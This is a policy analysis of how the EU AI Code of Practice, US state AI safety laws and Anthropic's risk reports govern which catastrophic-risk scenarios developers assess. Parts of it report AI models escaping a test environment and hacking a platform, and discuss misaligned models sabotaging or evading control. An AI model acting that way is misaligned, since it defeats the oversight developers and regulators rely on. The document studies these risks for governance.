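The code's reporting deadlines favour the company. It has to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the day of release, so officials may have no time to read it before people start using the model. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to three weeks later. The company must still provide an interim report that explains why it is going ahead with the release, but this can leave out the risk modelling. Because the deadline depends on putting the model on the market, the chapter sets no date for a Model Report on a model that a company uses only internally.

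Signatories must send the AI Office an unredacted Model Report unless national security laws require redactions. This exception could plausibly apply to an American company's work on nuclear or biological weapons risks, where some details may be classified.

If the supplier attack happened, the company would have to be much more specific with the AI Office. Its incident reports would have to give the chain of events that led to the harm, the model's part in it and, eventually, the root cause (Measure 9.2). The first report would be due within two days if the attack caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

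### Whether the AI Office would learn of a dropped scenario

No measure expressly requires the company to tell anyone that it considered the supplier attack. Two passages might still cover it.

Measure 7.3 opens with the results of risk identification and analysis "and any information relevant to understanding them". The list of items that follows is a minimum under the chapter's glossary. The AI Office could argue that nobody can understand a Model Report with one blackout scenario without knowing what else the staff considered. The company could answer that the list is already long and precise, and that the drafters would have listed rejected scenarios if they had wanted them included.

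The AI Office would have a better case under Measure 10.1. The chapter defines risk assessment to include identification, and identification includes developing scenarios, so dropping a scenario counts as a risk assessment decision. Samwald and colleagues also want people to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. But they did not define a "key" decision, and staff who spent one meeting on the supplier attack might not regard dropping it as one. They could record that they adopted the direct attack as their scenario for cyber offence without mentioning the alternative.

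Measure 10.1 therefore probably covers a scenario that staff debated and excluded, but not one that they dismissed in a few minutes, and the quick dismissals may well include the worst mistakes. Companies can also keep these records in different places and compile them only when the AI Office asks, and the ten-year retention rule seems to apply only to the other records in the measure. An official who had never heard of the supplier attack could still find it by asking for every scenario that staff considered and dropped, with their reasons, if the company had kept a list.

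The choice of scenarios can also determine whether a model gets outside scrutiny. Appendix 2 lets a company classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with an earlier "safe reference model". The company then need not involve outside evaluators before release, give researchers free access afterwards or publish a summary. Among other conditions, the company must foresee no materially different risk scenario for the new model, and the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. If staff never wrote down the supplier attack for either model, they will find no difference in that risk when they compare the two lists of scenarios.

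This exemption matters less for a company's strongest new model, which will normally beat its predecessors on benchmarks. Companies will probably use it mainly for smaller models and minor updates, and they must justify it to the AI Office. The March 2025 draft contained a narrower exemption, for models derived directly from a safe one, and the drafters warned that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole". The final version allows comparison with any model that was on the market before the chapter was published, even if that model has not been through the code's assessment. The company must know enough about that model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

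### What changed between March and July 2025

The March draft was stricter in other ways too. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) would have required at least one scenario for each risk. Each scenario had to include the pathways to harm and the sources of the risk, and take account of foreseeable misuse, whether negligent, reckless or deliberate. Companies would have had to give numerical estimates where possible and explain in the Model Report how they chose which risks to assess. If a model was approaching a new risk tier, they would have had to document all their risk assessment decisions, not just the key ones, before the next stage of development.

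The draft also gave outsiders a wider role. Companies would have obtained independent "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before a release, but the final chapter kept only the model evaluations. It also dropped companies' commitment to answer the AI Office's questions, in interviews if necessary.

The July text is stronger on some points. It makes risk modelling compulsory, whereas the March draft only suggested it as one method, and the results go to the AI Office. The random samples of test results are new. Companies must keep their main documentation for at least ten years after release, whereas the March draft would have let them discard it a year after retiring the model.

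The March draft might not have caught the missing scenario. The company in the example would have met the one-scenario minimum with its direct-attack scenario. It would have had to explain why it assessed cyber offence, but not why it chose one route to a blackout over another. Losing the interviews and the wider outside assessments probably mattered more. An assessor who asked staff how they had settled on the direct attack might have heard about the supplier.

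The public disclosure requirements shrank over two rounds of drafting. The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, required companies to publish their frameworks and Model Reports, with redactions. In the March draft, Oliver and colleagues noted that publishing these documents was already common practice in the industry, but they limited the requirement to cases where publication was necessary to assess and mitigate risk. The public summary would still have covered the company's methods and its reasons for releasing the model. In July the drafters dropped the methods and reasons from the summary's required contents and kept the results and the safeguards.

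Over the same months, the protection for commercial information grew. In March, companies could cut such information only if revealing it would harm them out of proportion to the benefit for society. The final text in July let them cut it simply because it was sensitive, so someone challenging a cut could no longer rely on the argument that the benefit to society justified the harm.

### The case for flexibility and confidentiality

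The drafters had reasons for leaving the requirements general. They removed numerical performance indicators from several measures because companies could game them. A fixed number of scenarios would have the same weakness, since a company required to write ten for every risk could write ten poor ones. Methods also change quickly, and a "state of the art" standard can change with them, while a detailed checklist from 2025 would become outdated.

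This kind of flexibility depends on someone applying the standard. If a company decides how many scenarios are appropriate and nobody asks about the rest, it may never learn what the regulator considers inadequate. A duty to list the rejected scenarios would have less of this problem, since it doesn't fix the number of scenarios or the method. A company could still pad the list or omit an awkward scenario, but it would have to do so deliberately.

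The drafters wrote that they changed the publication rule to bring it closer to the AI Act. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate risks but not to inform the public, so a general duty to publish would have had a weak legal basis. Presumably this is why they required publication only where it is needed to assess and mitigate risks.

Even so, "necessary" could be read broadly. Electricity companies and their supplier cannot prepare for an attack that nobody has described to them, so warning them is one way to mitigate the risk. The March draft supported this argument by naming public awareness, society's resilience and the detection of risks as purposes of publication. The final chapter omits these purposes and does not specify who judges necessity, so the company makes the first judgement, and it has an obvious interest in reading the word narrowly.

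The case for confidentiality is strong where details are dangerous, as in a full account of the supplier attack. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and Samwald and colleagues apply it to everything companies send to the AI Office under the chapter. Company staff may write more candidly for readers who cannot pass the document on. They may also include commercially valuable details that help officials judge the risk, such as how they trained the model.

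None of this requires keeping a scenario's existence secret. If the company published that it had considered attacks through shared suppliers and excluded them, a power engineer could object that excluding them was a mistake. Under the present rules, the AI Office would have to spot the mistake largely on its own.

Outside researchers can also help after a release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5), unless the exemption for similar models applies. It cannot normally block them from publishing for more than 30 business days. A researcher with the searching attitude that Anderljung and colleagues recommended might discover that the model is good at finding flaws in control software. The company would then have to consider whether this undermined its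 original assessment and called for an updated Model Report. External evaluation works best for scenarios that testing the model's abilities can reveal, and is less useful for finding a mistaken belief about a supplier's defences.

### What a member of the public can find

Measure 10.2 suggests that companies publish their summaries on their own websites, but it does not set a title or standard format. The European Commission's page on the code links to the chapters and names the signatories but does not list any summaries of Model Reports. People looking for a summary have to search each company's website and work out whether a document released with a model is meant to be one.

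Companies were publishing relevant material before the code existed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matches passages from more than a dozen companies' safety frameworks and model cards (documents describing a model's abilities, tests and limits) to the measures in the March draft. The paper does not assess whether the companies comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with Measure 2.1.

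These comparisons can show that a company has no policy on, say, harmful manipulation, which is a compulsory risk under the code. They are much less useful for learning about scenarios, because a framework covers all of a company's models and would not normally record which ways of causing a blackout its staff considered for a particular model. A summary of the Model Report could provide that detail, but a company can meet Measure 10.2 without describing any of the scenarios it analysed.

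Companies must include a log of changes whenever they update a Model Report. Ziosi, another of the code's vice-chairs, and her colleagues later recommended much the same for risk registers. The AI Office receives the log, but Measure 10.2 does not specifically require a public one, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a scenario disappeared between versions.

### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

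The AI Office could not enforce the duties for the first year after they took effect in August 2025. It relied on cooperation and on a taskforce of signatories that it chairs. At the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, officials explained how companies could use information about a model's use after release to assess its risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). They also discussed clauses that let a company go further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system, and said that companies should rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. The taskforce could also settle what counts as an appropriate set of scenarios, or whether "key decisions" include rejected ones.

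The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They allow it to demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to take particular measures and restrict the model's access to the EU market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models even before release. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. A direct question about dropped scenarios is therefore more powerful than the documentation rules, because a company that left one out of its answer would risk a fine for the omission itself.

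On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. His firm represents AI developers in the EU and had found the earlier supervision very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

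The Commission has not named the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests. She said the Commission had not written to every company because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

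Virkkunen said the main concern was how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also wanted to know how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. These are sensible priorities after a summer of security incidents, one of which involved OpenAI models and the AI platform Hugging Face. The answers about evaluators' access could show whether companies let outsiders see more than the model. Virkkunen did not mention how companies choose their scenarios, though the requests may go further than her summary.

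The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and has opened channels for complaints, for companies that build on other developers' models, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could matter most for scenario selection. Outsiders learned partly from internal memos why the nuclear team had left out its quality assurance section. An employee who attended the meeting about the supplier attack and thought the decision was wrong could now report it to the AI Office in confidence.

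## US state laws: published frameworks, confidential summaries and audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish their whole safety frameworks on their websites, while the EU code asks for a summary at most. But California officials receive much less information than EU officials do, and no state agency gets anything like the EU's Model Report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its wording.

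SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom also set up a working group to propose an alternative. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended principles based on "trust but verify". Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the recommendations, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

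California's SB 53 became less demanding as it went through the legislature. An early version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030 and a protocol describing "in specific detail" how a developer tests for catastrophic risks. Lawmakers first cut the audits, then replaced the protocol with a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" a list of topics (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

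### Which scenarios count

Nearly every duty in SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term settles in advance which scenarios a company must cover. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

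- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Some invented scenarios show where the boundaries probably lie.

| Scenario | Covered? | Why |
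|---|---|---|
| Amateurs release a pathogen with a model's expert-level help and kill 100,000 people | Yes | It is help with a weapon |
| Criminals direct a model through an attack on an electricity company, and the blackout kills 5,000 people | Probably not | Humans supervise the model throughout, and it obeys its user |
| A model that someone has left running unsupervised carries out the same attack | Yes | It is a cyberattack without human oversight |
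| A model's false claims persuade many people to refuse a vaccine, and thousands die | No | Persuasion is not on the list |
| A chatbot's medical advice kills 60 people in 60 separate cases | No | There is no single incident |

The law covers help that a model gives people with weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts more or less by itself. A company in California could therefore leave out the previous section's two blackout scenarios if the attackers stay in charge of the model. The state might argue that a model has evaded its developer's control once criminals strip out its safeguards, but in that case the criminals, rather than the model, would have evaded that control.

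The definition also has exclusions, including one for information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company could plausibly use this exclusion to drop a biological scenario, arguing that a determined person could find everything in published papers. Whether that is a good reason depends on how much the model helps by finding, combining and correcting the information, which an outside virologist would want to debate.

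The phrase "foreseeable and material" sets no numerical cut-off, unlike the federal rule for nuclear waste repositories. Staff who think a scenario is too far-fetched can treat it as outside the definition without recording why.

The list of catastrophic risks works much like the old design-basis accidents for reactors. Outsiders can easily check that a company has covered weapons, unsupervised attacks and loss of control, but the company has no duty to look for other kinds of catastrophe. The EU code is vague about scenarios, but it does require companies to look for other kinds.

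The law is also limited to frontier models, which it defines as models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations). A model trained with less is not covered, however capable it is. The full duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but this review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

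### What each document has to reveal

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, the response to incidents, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The list does not include how staff identify risks or choose scenarios. The last item comes closest to naming a scenario, with its reference to a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" inside the company. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

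A company must issue a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Those other steps could include how it selected risk scenarios, but only if its framework already makes a commitment about scenario selection. Otherwise, the summaries can leave out the scenarios, the reasons for choosing them, and any scenarios that staff considered but dropped.

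SB 53 requires no transparency report for models that a company uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The law doesn't specify what the summary must contain. The office must restrict it to staff who need to know, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. The annual report that the office must produce from 2027 covers incidents but not these summaries. An official who receives three paragraphs on internal use would have to guess what the full assessment contained. The law gives the office no express right to ask for the full assessment. Proposals for fuller reporting on internal use try to fill this gap.

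California is stricter than the EU about redactions. A company may cut text from a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe the nature of the cut and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. If lawyers blacked out the pathogen scenario in a company's published report, readers would at least know that something about biological weapons was missing.

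Companies can easily avoid this rule, though, because the transparency report consists of summaries, and leaving something out of a summary is not a redaction. A company that never puts the pathogen scenario into its summary has no redaction to mark or justify.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that dropped the pathogen scenario could violate this rule if it then announced that it had analysed every plausible route to a biological attack, but it would run little risk if it made no such claim.

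SB 53's duty to report incidents also depends on definitions. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If nobody is hurt and no catastrophe follows, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026, in the best-known loss of control so far, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. State officials said this did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

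OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly serve to hinder competitors.

SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a prohibited statement or break their own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law also bars smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but sets no fine for doing so.

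Companies thus have to give reasons for changing a framework and for redacting a document, but never for leaving out a scenario.

### OpenAI's framework as a test

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, which it presents as applying parts of its existing safety approach to specific legal obligations. The table of contents follows the EU code closely, with separate sections on identifying "systemic" risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. The framework has risk tiers for the four risks that are compulsory in the EU. This is broader than California requires, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include harmful manipulation and its ten topics don't include identifying risks.

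Anthropic's framework under the same law has a somewhat different list: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI sabotage; and loss of control over AI. Anyone can compare the two lists and ask Anthropic why its own leaves out manipulation.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's framework commits it to assess every new model for all four risks and place it in one of three tiers for each, with different safeguards for each tier. The reports released with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September mention no tiers and have no sections that correspond to the four risks.

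OpenAI had published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the regulations.

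The published documents don't show whether staff assigned the tiers. If they did, the transparency reports probably lacked a summary that the law requires. If they didn't, OpenAI broke its own framework. OpenAI might argue that the Preparedness evaluations served as the assessment. That is plausible for cyberattacks, but it is hard to see which of the evaluations covered loss of control.

The Midas Project could notice the gap because OpenAI had named the four risks beforehand. A published framework lets outsiders compare what a developer promised with the results it reports. They could do the same with scenarios if a framework named any, for example by promising to examine whether a model could copy itself to an outside server. The comparison doesn't work for a scenario that appears in neither the framework nor the results.

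### Does anyone verify compliance?

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that the law only requires developers to follow through on their rules, and that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". SB 53 also doesn't give any agency the job of checking whether they follow through, or the power to inspect a model, interview staff or order an audit. A company's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but a company that uses very few may well comply.

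Ziosi and twelve others, led by Scott Singer, defend the law more fully in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They argue that policymakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. It relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it lets government bodies verify what the companies claim.

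The second half of that description seems generous to SB 53 as enacted. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives short summaries. The Attorney General can sue, and could then demand internal documents as in any lawsuit, but would first need grounds for suspicion. Ziosi and her co-authors, who do not want SB 53 to be the final word, partly concede the point. They write that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate and assess, and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

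They say several early choices will shape how California manages AI risks for years, including how detailed the frameworks are, which companies the law covers and how officials sort incident reports. SB 53 leaves the level of detail almost entirely to the companies. It requires a description of the company's "approach" but sets no minimum level of detail, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to write rules about frameworks. The Attorney General can seek a fine from a company that fails to publish a "compliant document" and might argue that a page of generalities doesn't comply, but the law's text would give a court little basis for deciding.

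State laws appear to let frameworks vary considerably in how much detail they give about scenario selection. One framework might list "biological weapons" and a capability threshold, while another might explain who proposes scenarios, who can veto them and what record they keep.

Whistleblowers are probably the best answer to the criticism that nobody verifies what developers disclose. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many of the people who choose scenarios. They can report concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports with their directors every quarter.

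To be protected as a whistleblower under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that it poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An employee who objected when colleagues dropped the pathogen scenario might qualify. One who objected to dropping the blackout scenario would have a weaker case, because a human-directed attack is probably not a catastrophic risk under the law, and omitting it from the analysis breaks no rule. That employee might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

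John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute gives a different reply in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. He may be right, but that is an argument for going without prescriptive safety rules, and an auditor doesn't need such rules to check whether a company has kept its own promises.

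### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws because of its audits. All three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten topics. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since the big developers operate everywhere.

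| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| The framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
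| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

New York lawmakers restored some of the detail that California lawmakers had removed. The amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. A company needs this office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office can share the summaries with other government bodies, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share such reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

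The office can also make rules. It may consider further requirements to report or publish information if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring companies to send it a list of the scenarios they considered and dropped, with reasons, would seem to fall within this power. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, is responsible for enforcement in the state and announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

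The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes the audits that lawmakers had removed from California's bill. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move from transparency to verification.

From 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which falls short of the independence that Anderljung and colleagues wanted. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Such firms are scarce, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the later start gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary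 skills.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's rules on the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and misleading statements, including whether it has followed its own framework. The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It can insist that the auditor read the material on its own premises, and it can forbid copying or restrict note-taking.

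The audit report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

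Oddly, even if the Attorney General or the emergency management agency asks to see the audit report, the company can make the same redactions that the act permits for public documents. Yet the act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might obtain one some other way.

### Would the auditor find the missing pathogen?

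Suppose the company from the first section, which dropped the pathogen scenario as "not credible", has a framework promising that staff will "consider a range of biological scenarios". The auditor asks for evidence and sees the minutes of a meeting where staff discussed four. The staff did what the framework promised, so the auditor has no deviation to report. The auditor may think dropping the pathogen scenario was a mistake, but the audit covers compliance, and the act doesn't require an opinion on the scenarios.

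The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor better grounds for asking to see the company's risk scenarios. The audit covers compliance with this ban, which applies to everything the company states about catastrophic risk. If the company states in its transparency report that a thorough assessment found the biological risk to be low, an auditor can hardly judge whether that is misleading without seeing what staff assessed and what they left out. A conscientious auditor would therefore ask for the full list of scenarios, but a less conscientious one could accept the company's word, which is roughly what happens at the lowest of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues defined.

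Readers of the published report will have some way to tell the two apart, because the auditor must describe the nature of the information reviewed. If that description includes policies and training records but no risk assessments, the audit is not evidence about scenarios.

### Liability for one's own words

Another objection is that these laws give companies a reason to promise as little as possible, because they fine a company for breaking a framework it wrote itself.

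Two hypothetical developers each analyse the same three ways a model could help someone make a pathogen. The first developer's framework promised at least five, with a probability for each and a review of the exclusions by an outside virologist. The second's promised to "consider relevant scenarios". Only the first has broken the law, because it did less than its framework promised. Its lawyers will presumably suggest a rewrite, and they can delete the whole passage and still have a lawful framework, because scenario selection is not one of the ten required topics.

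OpenAI's disputes in 2026 give this objection some support. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards against misbehaviour that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards for a narrower set of cases. The ambiguity helped OpenAI's defence, whereas in September the company was in difficulty over one of its more precise commitments, to place every model in a numbered tier for each risk.

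Two disputes with one company do not establish a trend, and some pressures work against one. A company that weakens its framework must publish and justify the change, which gives journalists and competitors something to quote. This protects existing commitments but does not encourage companies to write detailed frameworks in the first place.

The fines are also small. For a company with revenue of $500 million, just large enough for the full duties to apply, California's maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. For the biggest developers, it is trivial. A fine this small is unlikely to deter a developer from writing a useful framework, but it is equally unlikely to make the developer follow it. Being found to have broken a safety law would probably hurt the developer more than the fine, and its lawyers will want to avoid that too.

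EU rules may do more to keep frameworks specific. A company that writes a single framework for both the EU and California, as OpenAI seems to have done, must include what the EU code requires, and may be liable in California for breaking promises that California law doesn't require. It could avoid this by writing a separate, less detailed framework for the United States.

Audits don't remove the incentive to write a vague framework, and might strengthen it. A vague framework is easier to comply with, so its developer is more likely to get a clean audit report. Readers may then take that report as a judgment on safety, which is the kind of false confidence that Anderljung and colleagues warned about.

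It would help to have a minimum standard that companies don't write themselves. New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail" is a start, though how much detail is enough is open to dispute. A further bill in the New York State Senate (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and to review those standards every year, taking account of incidents and gaps in the existing rules. The bill does not mention scenarios, so the office would have to decide whether frameworks must explain how staff choose them.

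## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes far more of its reasoning than the state laws require. Since October 2025 it has written long reports arguing, claim by claim, that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. It has also let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read unpublished versions of these reports and publish criticisms. METR has found faults, including a risk scenario that Anthropic had left out. But Anthropic chose METR as the reviewer and decided what METR could read, and nobody outside the company could make Anthropic change the reports.

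### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published on 28 October 2025, was the first of these documents. It described itself as practice for duties that the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, might later impose. The policy required a written case about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) once a model could automate enough AI research. According to Anthropic, the case had to identify "the most immediate and relevant" misalignment risks and explain how the company had mitigated them. Claude Opus 4 had not reached that level, so Anthropic (2025) said the pilot was not "load-bearing".

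The pilot covers sabotage, which roughly means that a model misuses the access an organisation has given it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. It excludes deliberate misuse by people because the policy already dealt with that. This reason is sensible, and readers can check it.

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explained how the team built its scenarios. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report with nine "representative" pathways to catastrophic harm. Studying models in real use also exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

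Consulting hundreds of people makes it less likely that a whole field of expertise was absent, as in the earlier example of a security team with no virologist. But "representative" means the nine pathways stand for a larger set. The analysis probably covers a tenth pathway well enough if it depends on the same safeguards as one of the nine, but may not cover it at all if it depends on something else. The policy's wording did not help readers judge this, because it called for the company to identify the most relevant risks but did not call for a list of the ones it had considered and dropped.

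Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. It stopped collecting evidence on 20 August, finished the report on 26 October, and extended the conclusion to future models within a stated scope.

METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the overall assessment but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. METR had read the drafts with and without redactions, along with other unpublished material, so it knew what the company was withholding from the public. Ordinary readers could at least learn that someone outside the company had seen the redacted text.

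METR considered this much closer than earlier exercises to the scrutiny it wanted, but warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. It also wanted outsiders to do their own risk assessments, which might start from different scenarios.

### Rules that Anthropic writes for itself

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and added regular "Risk Reports" on all its deployed models. Under the current version, in force since 8 July, Anthropic is to publish the reports online with redactions, for example of details about training methods and partner organisations. It says only that it will "aim" to have credible, independent parties examine the reports, so it would not break its word if it tried and failed to get a review.

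An amendment of 29 April also allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. It is the only body mentioned in the policy's published history that could require a review that managers did not want, though it could not make them accept the findings. The Trust had not requested a review by the time the August report came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought it should at the very least do so next time.

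The company can also change the rules quickly. It issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The August report has sections on changes made since the previous report to two risk thresholds, the dates a report covers, redactions and the review process.

One of those changes affected which biological scenarios count. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepts in the August report that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". That may be right,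 since a model that saves an expert some time is less worrying than one that replaces the expert. But the threshold determines which scenarios count, as the definition of catastrophic risk does in California's law, and here the company being assessed can change it.

Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of successive versions, so outsiders can see each change and argue about it. This is better than the EU code, which guarantees a log of changes to the Model Report only to the AI Office. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says the Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

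### A scenario that METR found missing

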